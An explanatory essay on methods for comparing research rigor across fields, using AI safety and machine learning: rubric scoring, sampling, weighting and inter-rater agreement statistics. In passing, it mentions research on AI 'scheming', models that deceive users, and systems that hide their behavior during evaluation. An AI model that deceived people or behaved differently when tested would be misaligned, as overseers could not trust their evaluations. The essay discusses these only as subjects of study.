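# Comparing Research Rigor Between Scientific Fields: Methods and Pitfalls, with AI Safety and Machine Learning as the Test Case

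## What it means to compare the rigor of two fields

Rigor is how well a study's methods and reasoning support its claims. People also say that one field's research is more rigorous than another's, and they now make such claims about AI safety. AI safety research tries to prevent harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over a very capable one. Its technical core is alignment, the work of keeping a system's objectives and behavior compatible with human values. Critics usually compare AI safety with mainstream machine learning, meaning research whose main aim is not safety and that appears at general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML.

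Researchers can test whether one field is more rigorous than another, but they first have to define rigor, decide which work belongs to each field, and specify what question they are using the numbers to answer.

### The dispute over AI safety

In December 2023, members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose new AI safety institute was going to fund outside research. They called AI safety research findings "often self-referential" and said they lacked the quality that comes from revising work after expert criticism (quoted in a press release from the Office of Rep. Foushee, 2023).

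Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a news article from late 2025, suggests how that could happen. Safety research has moved out of universities and into AI companies and non-profits. Some researchers publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, partly because even the fastest conferences take about three months. A few donors fund much of the work outside the companies, and many of the researchers are friends or housemates. The article discloses that one of those donors, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers inside the companies face a different pressure. A former OpenAI employee described a review process in which most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look.

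A narrower criticism comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming", an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers in those earlier studies read human traits into animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. The criticism applies to only one of the field's many research programs. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* covers more of the field, describing a community that produces knowledge through forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and in which moral convictions and factual claims have fused.

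These are reasons why weak findings might survive in AI safety, but they don't show that fewer survive in machine learning, and some of Transformer's own reporting is evidence against that. Overworked computer science reviewers give papers to ChatGPT, often enough that ICML extended its ethics page to condemn the practice. Machine learning researchers of every kind also post preprints, and their colleagues have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before a conference.

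The forums themselves have hosted a version of the argument. One academic complained there that alignment writing had no established standards of rigor like those of machine learning, so that trends and personalities decided which research the field valued. A commenter predicted that the forums would soon reproduce many of machine learning's own faults. The faults in question were already a few years old. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, had described four:

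- Authors present speculation as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalization, a training technique, credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", never defined the term precisely, and saw later authors repeat the idea as fact.
- Authors change several things at once and don't find out which change produced the gain.
- Authors add mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies. The paper behind Adam, a very effective training algorithm, included a convergence theorem of doubtful relevance, and the proof later turned out to be wrong.
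- Authors choose words that claim too much, such as "reading comprehension" for accurate predictions on one dataset.

Lipton and Steinhardt said they were not judging the overall quality of machine learning, and that its reproducibility had improved a good deal. They took examples from their own papers and, by preference, from established researchers they admired. Examples chosen this way don't show how common the faults were. Without that rate, the commenter's prediction has no baseline, and nobody can check whether alignment writing has caught up with machine learning's faults.

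An opposing argument is that machine learning is too low a standard for AI safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, grants that mainstream AI has real norms, including shared benchmarks, reproducibility checklists and code release. But a machine learning paper typically shows that a system can do something and reports its average performance, while a safety claim has to show that a system will not do something, even in the worst case. That includes cases where users attack the system or the system hides its behavior during the test. Navaie concludes that the worse and less reversible the possible failure, the stronger the evidence must be.

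Showing that a system rarely fails takes many tests. Suppose a system passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The tests therefore support, at 95% confidence, a claim that the system fails less than about once in a hundred uses. A claim of less than once in a thousand needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Both calculations assume that real use resembles the tests, which is false if someone attacks the system or if the model behaves differently under evaluation. Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie cites that figure only as an analogy, because alignment lacks both the base rates and the well-defined failure modes needed to calculate a similar figure.

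The principle seems right where it applies, but it applies to fewer safety papers than one might expect. A paper reporting that a model deceived its users under certain conditions needs one well-documented case, not thousands of clean runs. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts AI research papers from 2020 to 2025, the largest group of safety papers (761 of 2,182) concerned interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. An interpretability paper need not claim that any system is safe. Navaie also concedes that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, and settles for research records that outsiders can inspect and contest.

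### Rigor and the things people measure in its place

Since rigor concerns the fit between evidence and claim, a small study with a modest claim can be more rigorous than a large one with a grand claim. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) defines rigor slightly differently, as the disciplined use of methods and standards that support a field's aims, and adds that AI spans too many disciplines for one uniform standard. Taken strictly, this view would make it hard to compare fields with different aims. The fit between evidence and claim is easier to compare across fields, because a reader can examine it whether the paper contains a theorem, a benchmark score or a safety test.

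It is also hard to see from the outside, so people tend to measure something nearby.

*Transparency* is how much of the work others can inspect, including the code, data, and model. Transparency helps outsiders find errors but doesn't remove them, and a company that withholds its model may still have run a sound experiment.

*Completeness of reporting* is how much of the procedure a paper describes. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) relay the hypothesis that a field with well-established methods may follow good practice more often yet report it less, presumably because researchers see no need to mention it. If so, counting reported practices could rank two fields in the wrong order.

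*Reproducibility* is getting the same result from the same data and methods. A result can reproduce perfectly even when its explanation is wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a series of improvements that researchers first credited to new network designs and others later traced to better tuning of the training settings. The scores could still have been perfectly repeatable. Nguyen distinguishes results reproducibility, in which a fresh implementation gives statistically similar values, from inferential reproducibility, in which the conclusion survives a change in the experimental setup. Only inferential reproducibility comes close to rigor.

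*Prestige* is the standing of the venue or the authors. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, covers only peer-reviewed work and treats that limit as "ensuring a standard of quality and rigor". This filter is sensible for a review, but using it in a comparison of rigor would assume part of the answer. Reviewers also respond to things other than rigor. Early in his doctorate, Lipton was advised to put more equations into a paper because equations tend to persuade reviewers.

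Olteanu and colleagues hold that AI researchers mostly equate rigor with the correct use of mathematical, statistical and computational methods. They instead propose six facets of rigor, and the examples below are theirs.

| Facet | What it concerns | How work can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | The background knowledge behind the question | Predicting criminality from photographs of faces |
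| Normative | The values and conventions that shape the work | Replacing human study participants with AI personas, against the values of the research they are meant to serve |
| Conceptual | The ideas under study and their definitions | Measuring "hallucination" without saying which of its several meanings applies |
| Methodological | The choice and use of methods | Ranking models on a benchmark with many wrong labels |
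| Reporting | Which findings appear, and in what form | Averaging a recommender system's results by rating, when averaging by user would favor a different system |
| Interpretative | The conclusions drawn from the findings | Inferring expert-level mathematical reasoning from a benchmark score |

A study that tries to predict people's character from their faces could have a large dataset, a held-out test set, comparisons of several models, error bars and publicly released code. It would easily pass a checklist of good methodological practices. But it rests on the idea that a face reveals character, which is physiognomy, a pseudoscience, and as Olteanu and colleagues point out, careful statistics do little for a baseless premise.

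The facets also depend on one another. Researchers who haven't settled what they mean by a term will struggle to measure it, and a poor measurement limits what anyone can conclude. This is a reason to be wary of a single combined score, in which tidy reporting would appear to make up for an unsound question. Olteanu and colleagues argue for their list without testing it, and they admit that the boundaries between facets are blurry. The normative facet fits least well with a definition of rigor based on support for claims, since authors can leave their values unstated and still support their claims.

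### The parts of a comparison

Comparing two fields requires a population of work from each. Researchers can't read everything, so they draw a sample from a list, called the sampling frame, and work missing from that list can't affect the result. The frame of *AI Safety for Everyone* leaves out preprints and forum posts, although the review describes preprint servers as often the first outlet for safety research. *Whose Safety?* reports that 97.1% of its safety papers appeared at machine learning and language-processing venues. The remaining 63 papers appeared at three ethics venues, so the percentage doesn't measure how much safety work appears on forums and company blogs. It does show that the two populations overlap. A safety paper at NeurIPS is also a machine learning paper, and the rule that assigns it to one field can change the result of the comparison.

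The next choice is which unit to assess. Papers are the easiest to count, but one paper may contain both a well-supported claim and a careless one. A research program, a line of studies on one question, can be stronger than any of its papers if later studies check the earlier ones, or weaker if they all share a bad assumption. Summerfield and colleagues complain that a research program lacks theory, a problem that scores for individual papers could easily fail to reflect.

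A marker is an observable feature of a paper that serves as a sign of rigor, such as shared code or a confidence interval (a range that expresses the uncertainty of an estimate). A coder, either a person or a program, reads each paper and records whether the marker is there. Markers suit the reporting and methodological facets of rigor because these leave traces in the text, but judging whether a premise is sound takes knowledge from outside the paper.

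The coder also needs a standard, the level at which a paper passes. The standard can be the same for every paper or, as Navaie wants, higher for papers that make stronger claims.

Finally, the choice of summary figure can change which field ranks as more rigorous. In an invented example, five papers in one field each score 6 out of 10, and five in another score 9, 9, 9, 2 and 2. The second field has the higher average, 6.2 against 6, but if the passing mark is 5, all five papers in the first field pass and only three in the second do.

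### Three questions

"Is AI safety less rigorous than machine learning?" can mean at least three things. One is whether the average AI safety paper is less rigorous than the average machine learning paper. Another is whether the field itself causes the difference, so that the same people with the same resources would do less rigorous work under AI safety's habits and review. A third is whether each field meets the standard that its own claims require.

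The answers can come apart. In this invented example, coders check 100 papers from each field for a confidence interval.

| Papers with a confidence interval | AI safety | Mainstream machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| From companies | 18 of 60 | 6 of 20 |
| From universities | 24 of 40 | 48 of 80 |
| All papers | 42 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

Safety papers report an interval 12 percentage points less often on average. But in both fields, 30% of company papers and 60% of university papers report one, so the whole gap comes from the larger share of company papers in the safety sample. The kind of institution is a confounder here, meaning a factor that differs between the fields and also affects the scores, so that a reader mistakes its effect for the effect of the field. These numbers give no evidence that working in AI safety makes researchers less careful.

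Neither result shows whether the papers support their own claims. Suppose the 58 safety papers without an interval claim only that some behavior occurred at least once, which needs no interval, while the 46 machine learning papers without one claim a narrow win over a rival method, which needs one. Then it is the machine learning papers that fall short, despite their field's higher score. Now suppose, with the same counts, that all the safety papers claim a failure rate below one in a thousand. Then the 58 fall short, and so do any of the other 42 whose intervals extend above that rate.

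Much of the dispute over AI safety mixes these questions. The House members described the overall state of the field's findings, which is a question about averages, but they gave no averages. Transformer's article makes a causal argument that ideas get less scrutiny than they deserve because the community is closed. Testing that would require comparing safety papers with otherwise similar machine learning papers. Navaie asks whether safety research meets the standard its own claims require. The same work includes a small audit of eight alignment papers, which can help answer only that question because it has no machine learning papers for comparison.

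## Scoring papers against a rubric

A rubric is a written set of markers with rules for scoring each one. To compare two fields, researchers score a sample of papers from each and either report how common each marker is (its prevalence) or add the markers up into a score. This takes far less work than repeating experiments, and critics can dispute the result item by item. But several of the researchers' choices can determine which field scores higher before anyone scores a paper.

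### Building the rubric

The choice of markers depends on what the scores are for. To find out whether an outsider could reproduce AI experiments from the published papers, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, listed the information that person would need and grouped it under method, data and experiment. Heckman, Carver and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Empiricism and Norms of Reporting*, chose the items a reader of computing education research would need to repeat a study or pool it with others. London (2016), in *The Effect of Time Period, Field, and Coding Context on Rigor*, a dissertation about meta-analyses (studies that statistically combine the results of earlier ones), took ten points from a guide for readers of medical research. A list made for one purpose can serve another badly, so a list made to test reproducibility may not be a good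 test of rigor.

Each marker needs a rule that two coders working independently would apply in the same way. "Shares data", for example, leaves unclear how to score a paper whose data link is dead. In *An empirical assessment of transparency and reproducibility-related research practices*, Hardwicke, Wallach and colleagues (2020) checked 156 social science articles for raw data. Eleven reportedly had data available, but the coders could open only three of the datasets, and only two of those were complete and clearly documented. The rate of data sharing in this sample is therefore 7%, 2% or 1%, depending on the rule. Heckman and colleagues describe a similar spread in an earlier survey of a computing education conference, where 70% of papers had some empirical evaluation but only 28% were experimental.

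Rules still leave doubtful cases, so the rubric also needs tie-breaks. Navaie's audit of alignment papers scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (meets the threshold), and coders choose the lower score unless the paper explicitly supports the higher one. This makes the coding more consistent but lowers scores, probably most in fields whose authors describe their practices in words or places that coders don't expect. Heckman and colleagues partly avoid the problem by recording both how completely a paper supplies the information for each item and whether it puts that information under a heading or otherwise flags it. Readers of the results can then distinguish a paper that omits its study design from one that reports it without flagging it.

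Coders also need to know what evidence they may use. Navaie allows them the paper, its appendices and anything they can reach through its links. They may not infer good practice from an author's reputation, and an offer of data "on request" earns no credit unless the authors say how to get access. Without limits like these, coders would tend to fill gaps in papers from their own field with what they had heard about how the work was done, but wouldn't do the same for papers from other fields.

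The next step is a pilot, which shows where the rules fail. When Heckman and colleagues tried an early version of their rubric, they found papers that purported to be empirical studies but didn't report the number of participants. For the later version, pairs of researchers independently scored the first 50 of 427 papers, met to settle their differences, and revised the procedure for the rest. Hardwicke and colleagues tested their form on 15 articles and excluded them from the final sample. Excluding pilot papers seems to me the cleaner design, because the coders have already argued over them and fitted the rules to them.

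Researchers then register the protocol by depositing a dated copy in public before scoring the sample. Otherwise they could look at the early scores, drop the markers on which the "wrong" field did well, and leave no trace. Hardwicke and colleagues registered their protocol in July 2018 and an amended version in August 2019, and they list their departures from the original. They also disclose that a peer reviewer's comments led them to find and correct a sampling error. They date the start of data collection to May 2018, about eight weeks before the registration, perhaps because the pilot came first.

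Scoring is the slow part. Four members of Hardwicke's team divided up 250 articles, a fifth member scored every article again, and they discussed each disagreement. Data collection took 17 months. London and a second coder scored about 150 meta-analyses and needed 26 weekly meetings to keep interpreting the rules the same way.

### What three surveys found

Gundersen and Kjensmo's survey is now mostly of historical interest. They scored 400 papers from 2013 to 2016, 100 from each of two editions of AAAI and two of IJCAI, both general AI conferences. The papers documented between 20% and 30% of the items in each group, and no paper documented all of them. They had also predicted that documentation would improve over time. They counted their results as support for this prediction, but the support was thin, because only one of their six summary metrics rose significantly and the other five showed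 no change.

One item shows how much a coding rule can affect scores. Coders had to decide whether a paper contained an "explicit mention of the problem the research seeks to solve", as Gundersen and colleagues (2018) word it in a later article. Fewer than half the papers, which came from two leading conferences, passed, according to Gundersen's own account of the survey. Most authors whose papers failed probably thought the problem was obvious from the title or the benchmark, but under the rule the coders gave them no credit. A field whose authors habitually write a section called "Problem statement" would score better on this item without being any clearer about its problems.

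Hardwicke and colleagues drew their 250 articles at random from about 485,000 English-language social science articles published between January 2014 and April 2017. They applied some items only to certain types of article. For example, they looked for a funding statement in every article they could obtain, but for research materials (such as survey questions or software) only in empirical studies.

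| Item | Articles with it | Prevalence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Free public version | 101 of 250 | 40% (34–47%) |
| Funding statement | 74 of 236 | 31% (25–37%) |
| Conflict-of-interest statement | 36 of 236 | 15% (11–20%) |
| Materials reportedly available | 16 of 151 | 11% (7–16%) |
| Raw data reportedly available | 11 of 156 | 7% (2–13%) |
| Analysis scripts reportedly available | 2 of 156 | 1% (0–3%) |
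| Registered in advance | 0 of 156 | 0% (0–1%) |

The coding form for the social science study was based on two earlier investigations of biomedical articles, so some of the results could be compared. Disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest seemed worse in the social sciences. The comparison is loose because the samples and coders differed, but with similar forms, the coders were at least looking for roughly the same things.

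London compared four fields directly. Medical meta-analyses averaged 9.4 points on the ten-point rubric, against 6.6 in psychology, 6.3 in education and 5.7 in computer science. Medicine's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, and the differences among the other three were not. (The dissertation has some loose ends of its own: the sample size varies between 145 and 153, and scores on a scale from 0 to 10 run up to 11.)

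The rubric came from medicine and fits some papers in other fields poorly. Coders checked whether the authors had identified the treatment and stated methodological standards such as randomization. London adapted the wording for other fields, but the sample included a meta-analysis of gender differences in attitudes toward computers, which has no obvious treatment. The fields rank differently on two measures outside the rubric. Computer science papers averaged 0.36 tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, close to medicine's 0.40 and well above psychology's 0.06. Among papers that reported how often their own coders agreed, computer science had the highest average agreement, at 95%, but that figure comes from seven papers, and the differences between fields were not significant.

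Medicine may well be more rigorous than the other fields. Medical researchers assessed the quality of the studies they combined far more often than researchers elsewhere, and they disclosed more in papers about half as long. In computer science, London repeatedly found papers titled "meta-analysis" that only counted positive and negative results. She excluded these as false meta-analyses, which probably raised the field's score. Still, the ten-point score is better evidence that medical researchers follow medical guidance than that they are more rigorous by some neutral standard. A comparison of AI safety with machine learning could have the same problem, since machine learning's reproducibility checklists would favor machine learning and a rubric built around attacks on AI systems would favor AI safety.

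### Navaie's scores for alignment papers

Navaie's rubric is of the second kind, since it turns eight principles proposed for alignment research into scoring items. Navaie chose eight influential papers to try it on. Four are about training a model from human preferences, including the InstructGPT and Constitutional AI papers. Two are about red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures) and safety evaluation, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. One is about interpretability, and one is about robustness to inputs designed to fool a model. The table gives each group's average score.

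| Principle | What a score of 2 takes | Human preferences (4 papers) | Red-teaming (2) | Interpretability (1) | Robustness (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough released material for real scrutiny, or a documented plan for what stays private | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full reporting | Failures alongside successes, disclosed interests, a way to correct errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportionate claims | Clear metrics and baselines, and a robustness check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
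| Independent verification | A check by outsiders, or a release designed to support one | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Care of materials | Versioned, permanently archived code and data | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | A systematic attack with a stated threat model | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | A structured list of assumptions and unknowns, and a statement of remaining risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision relevance | Stated limits on the claim, and guidance for decision-makers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

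One person did most of the scoring. A second coder scored three of the eight papers, and the two agreed on 83% of the 24 scores they had in common. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalizes near misses less than large disagreements, was 0.79. Navaie presents these figures as a sign that other people can use the rubric, but warns that the small overlap leaves a wide margin of error. The papers were not a random sample, so their average scores can't be generalized to the field.

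Navaie writes that scores for independent verification were near zero in every group, but the table shows 0.75 or 1 for three of the four. The scoring rules may explain the mismatch, because a paper earns 1, half the maximum, for strong internal checks even if there was no outside replication or audit.

A zero also doesn't always count against a paper. Navaie's own proposal ties obligations to the stakes of a claim. It requires a red-team report only for work that claims to reduce catastrophic or deceptive failures, or that people will use to justify deployment or policy. But the audit scores every paper on all eight principles, with no option for "not applicable". An interpretability paper that makes no claim about safety in deployment therefore gets a zero for omitting red-teaming, even though the proposal wouldn't require it.

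In a separate pilot, Navaie scored ten alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers. Four of the papers were on learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. Navaie was the only coder, so there is no figure for agreement between coders. The pilot is the start of a registered study that will cover at least 30 papers with two coders.

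| Marker | Papers with it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Explicit remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers cites an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie puts most weight on this zero for independent verification, and argues that even the top of the interval, 27.8%, rules out the practice being common. But the interval accounts only for sampling error, not for a single coder's mistakes or for a marker that doesn't measure what it is meant to. An audit can happen before publication, but another team usually replicates a result afterward, too late for the original paper to cite it. Hardwicke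 and colleagues handled this better by searching the later articles that cited each paper. They found no replications either, so the zero may not be specific to alignment.

The 40% figure for worst-case results depends almost entirely on the mix of papers. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness had the marker, and none of the other six did. If the sample had included one red-teaming paper instead of three, and two more papers on human feedback, the figure would probably have been 20%. To estimate a rate for the whole field, researchers would need to know how large each of these areas is.

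Like the audit, the pilot has no machine learning papers for comparison, and none of the other rubric studies described above scores both fields. Navaie's 10% for transparency is not directly comparable to Gundersen and Kjensmo's 20% to 30%, because Navaie's figure is the share of papers that pass one marker, while theirs is the share of items that papers document, in work from a different period and under different rules. A direct test would need one rubric, coders who score both samples, and papers from the same years. Researchers would also have to show that the scores track rigor, which is so far an assumption. Navaie proposes a later study to test whether high-scoring papers hold up better when others try to replicate or challenge them.

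### When a marker changes its meaning

Some markers don't apply to some papers, such as dataset sharing for a proof or confidence intervals for a conceptual argument. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), an automated successor to the 400-paper survey, excludes theoretical papers because their reproducibility calls for a different kind of analysis. It adds that none of its seven markers is strictly necessary for every empirical paper either, since AI experiments range from simulated environments to fixed datasets.

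If coders enter a zero whenever an item doesn't apply to a paper, the field with more theory scores lower because of its theory papers. If they leave those papers out, the denominator changes from item to item, as it does in Hardwicke's results. Of the 236 articles that Hardwicke's team could obtain, 80 had no empirical data. Counting them would have cut the share of articles reporting available data from 7% to 5%.

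Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two fields have 100 papers each. The first has 60 empirical papers, 36 of which share code, and the second has 90, 45 of which share code. The second field leads by 45% to 36% when all papers are counted, but the first leads by 60% to 50% when only empirical papers are. Counting only empirical papers is better if the question is whether researchers share the code they have. But raters must then decide which papers are empirical, and if they are quicker to exclude papers without shared code in one field, they raise that field's score.

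Even a marker that applies to every paper is useless for comparison if nearly all papers pass or nearly all fail. In Navaie's pilot, a substantive discussion of limitations was enough to pass the marker for uncertainty, and nine papers in ten passed. In Navaie's audit, even an unstructured discussion of uncertainties would have earned a 1, but generic limitations earned nothing, and all eight papers scored zero. If machine learning papers scored the same way, both tests would show a tie, however differently the two fields handled uncertainty. A pilot on papers from *both* fields would reveal such markers early, and researchers could then adjust the standard for passing.

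The usual remedy is a separate rubric for each type of research. Heckman and colleagues use a base rubric for the general character of a study, then add others for experiments, surveys, and descriptive or persuasive papers. Coders check how researchers wrote and administered a survey's questions, and whether a position paper's argument is sound and supported by evidence. They can mark any item in the added rubrics "not applicable". More than 80% of the 427 papers had some empirical evaluation, but many did not properly report their research question, participants, study design or threats to validity. For most of these items, coders record only whether the information is present, so an empty discussion of threats to validity could pass as complete if it touched on each required point.

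Separate rubrics take more work, so Heckman and colleagues had two people apply the base rubric to each paper but only one apply the others, which required the most detailed judgments. Splitting papers by type also makes each sample smaller. If half of 100 papers have a marker, the 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either way, and with 25 papers it extends about 20. A researcher who splits each field into four types may therefore need four times as many papers to detect the same difference. Scores from different rubrics also aren't on the same scale. Seven out of ten on a rubric for experiments isn't equivalent to seven out of ten on a rubric for arguments, so the sound comparison is between experiments in one field and experiments in the other.

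### Weighting the markers

To give each paper a single score, you have to decide how much each marker counts. If field A shares code more often and field B reports confidence intervals more often, for example, those weights can determine which field scores higher.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that share code | 80% | 50% |
| Papers with confidence intervals | 20% | 45% |
| Score with equal weights | 50 | 47.5 |
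| Score with double weight on intervals | 40 | 46.7 |

With equal weights, A's score is (80 + 20) / 2 = 50 and B's is (50 + 45) / 2 = 47.5, so A ranks higher. If intervals count double, A's score is (80 + 2 × 20) / 3 = 40 and B's is (50 + 2 × 45) / 3 = 46.7, so B ranks higher.

A much smaller change than doubling the weight on intervals would reverse the ranking. Field A leads by 30 points on code and B by 25 on intervals, so the fields tie when an interval counts 30/25, or 1.2 times, as much as shared code. Weights of 1.1 and 1.3 therefore give opposite rankings, and it would be hard to justify choosing one over the other.

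Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the choice of markers also affects how much each quality counts. Suppose the researchers add data sharing as a third marker, and exactly the papers that share code also share data. A's score rises to 60 and B's to 48.3. A's lead grows from 2.5 points to 11.7 because openness now counts twice, even though the new marker adds no information about either field. Navaie's rubric has a milder overlap of this kind, since it counts disclosure of conflicts of interest toward both full reporting and decision relevance.

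Researchers can avoid most of this by publishing the markers separately and giving the range of weights over which a ranking holds. A field that leads on every marker will lead under any set of positive weights. But when the lead changes from marker to marker, as it does here, a single score mostly reflects how much importance its designer gave to code sharing compared with confidence intervals.

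## How far coders agree, and what agreement shows

Two people who apply the same rubric to the same paper often score it differently. Researchers therefore have two or more coders score some papers independently and measure their inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently they give the same paper the same score. Reliability can differ between two fields, and the most common statistic for measuring it can differ even if the coders work equally well in both.

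### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of papers on which the coders give the same answer. It can be high for uninteresting reasons. If 5% of papers have a marker, two coders who never open a paper and always answer no will agree every time. Cohen's kappa therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is raw agreement. Chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is how often the coders would match if each kept their own overall rate of yes answers but assigned them to papers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

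In this invented example, two coders score 100 papers for a common marker and another 100 for a rare one.

| | Common marker | Rare marker |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders answer yes | 45 | 0 |
| Both answer no | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second answers yes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

With the common marker, each coder answers yes for half the papers. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. With the rare marker, each coder answers yes for 5% of papers. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. The coders disagree on ten papers in both cases, but chance alone would produce 50 disagreements with the common marker and only about 9.5 with the rare one.

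The negative kappa partly reflects the coders' failure to agree that any paper had the rare marker, which leaves no evidence that either can recognize it. But kappa also falls as a marker becomes rarer, even if the coders' skill stays the same. Suppose each coder independently gets 5% of papers wrong in both fields. Kappa will be about 0.81 in a field where half the papers have the marker and about 0.45 in a field where 5% do. A reader who saw only the two kappas might conclude that the coders had been careless with the second field, or that its papers were unclear.

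Reporting agreement separately for yes and no answers shows which answer the coders have trouble agreeing on, unlike the 90% or the −0.05. For the common marker, the coders gave 100 yes answers between them, and 90 of those matched the other coder's answer. For the rare marker, they gave ten yes answers, none of which matched, and 190 no answers, of which 180 matched.

### Other coefficients

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected from pooling all the coders' answers and pairing them at random. It works with any number of coders, with missing scores and with ordered scales, but it assumes that the coders are interchangeable. Cohen's kappa is for two coders, and *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for using it with more than two. Fleiss' kappa can handle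 several coders and, like alpha, pools their answers.

Pooling doesn't solve the problem of rare markers. In the rare-marker example, 10 of the 200 pooled answers are yes, so two answers drawn at random would differ about 9.5% of the time. The coders differed 10% of the time, so alpha is about −0.05, the same as kappa.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumed that coders guess only on papers that are hard to score, and estimated how many such papers there are from how evenly the answers split. For a yes-or-no marker, chance agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of yes answers. With the rare marker this is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.89.

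The Brennan–Prediger coefficient assumes that a guessing coder would choose every available answer equally often, which makes chance agreement 50% for any yes-or-no marker.

| Coefficient | Source of chance agreement | Common marker | Rare marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each coder's own rate of yes | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | The pooled rate of yes | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Guessing on hard papers only | 0.80 | 0.89 |
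| Brennan–Prediger | Equal chances for every answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |

AC1 avoids the collapse, but its assumption can also fail, because a rare marker can still be hard to spot. The figure of 0.89 is generous for coders who never agreed on a yes. Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, chose AC1 because checklist data are often lopsided. Their raters scored 17 rheumatology articles against a 22-item reporting checklist, with an overall AC1 of 0.83. Agreement was highest on easy items, such as whether the article had an informative abstract, and lower on items about methods.

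Researchers also choose which verbal label to give a coefficient's value. *Identifying Quality Indicators* treats alphas of 0.68 and 0.72 as good enough for tentative conclusions. With a similar cutoff, the coders in the rare-marker example fail on alpha but pass easily on AC1. Researchers should therefore name their coefficient before scoring begins and publish the raw counts so that readers can calculate the others.

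### Three reviewers and 121 conference papers

Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) studied papers from the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) and published their disagreements along with their results. The prevalences they found are now dated, but the reasons they disagreed still matter to anyone building a rubric.

The reviewers looked at papers that proposed a new method for supervised learning, in which a system learns from labeled examples to predict the labels of new ones. They used a rubric to check whether each paper contained every step of an argument that the method works: an experiment, comparisons with suitable baselines (methods that the new one should beat), and a formal estimate of whether chance could explain the difference. They deliberately did not check whether the statistics were correct.

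Three reviewers, one with more than 15 years' experience and two more junior, screened 679 abstracts, kept 139 papers for full reading and then dropped 16 as ineligible. Two randomly chosen reviewers scored each paper. If they disagreed on any item, the third scored it too and they used the majority answer. Two more papers were excluded because their answers remained unsettled, which left 121. The last three columns of the table give Fleiss' kappa for each pair of reviewers.

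| Item | Papers with it | Senior and junior 1 | Senior and junior 2 | Junior 1 and junior 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on synthetic data | 35 of 121 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Test on real-world data | 120 of 121 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Uninformed baseline (a stand-in for guessing) | 11 of 121 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| State-of-the-art baseline | 66 of 121 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| If none, an explanation | 3 of 55 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
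| If none, a reasonable alternative | 40 of 57 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Confidence intervals | 39 of 121 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Source or derivation for the intervals | 0 of 39 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Formal comparison of methods | 4 of 120 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Statement of what the results generalize to | 9 of 121 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

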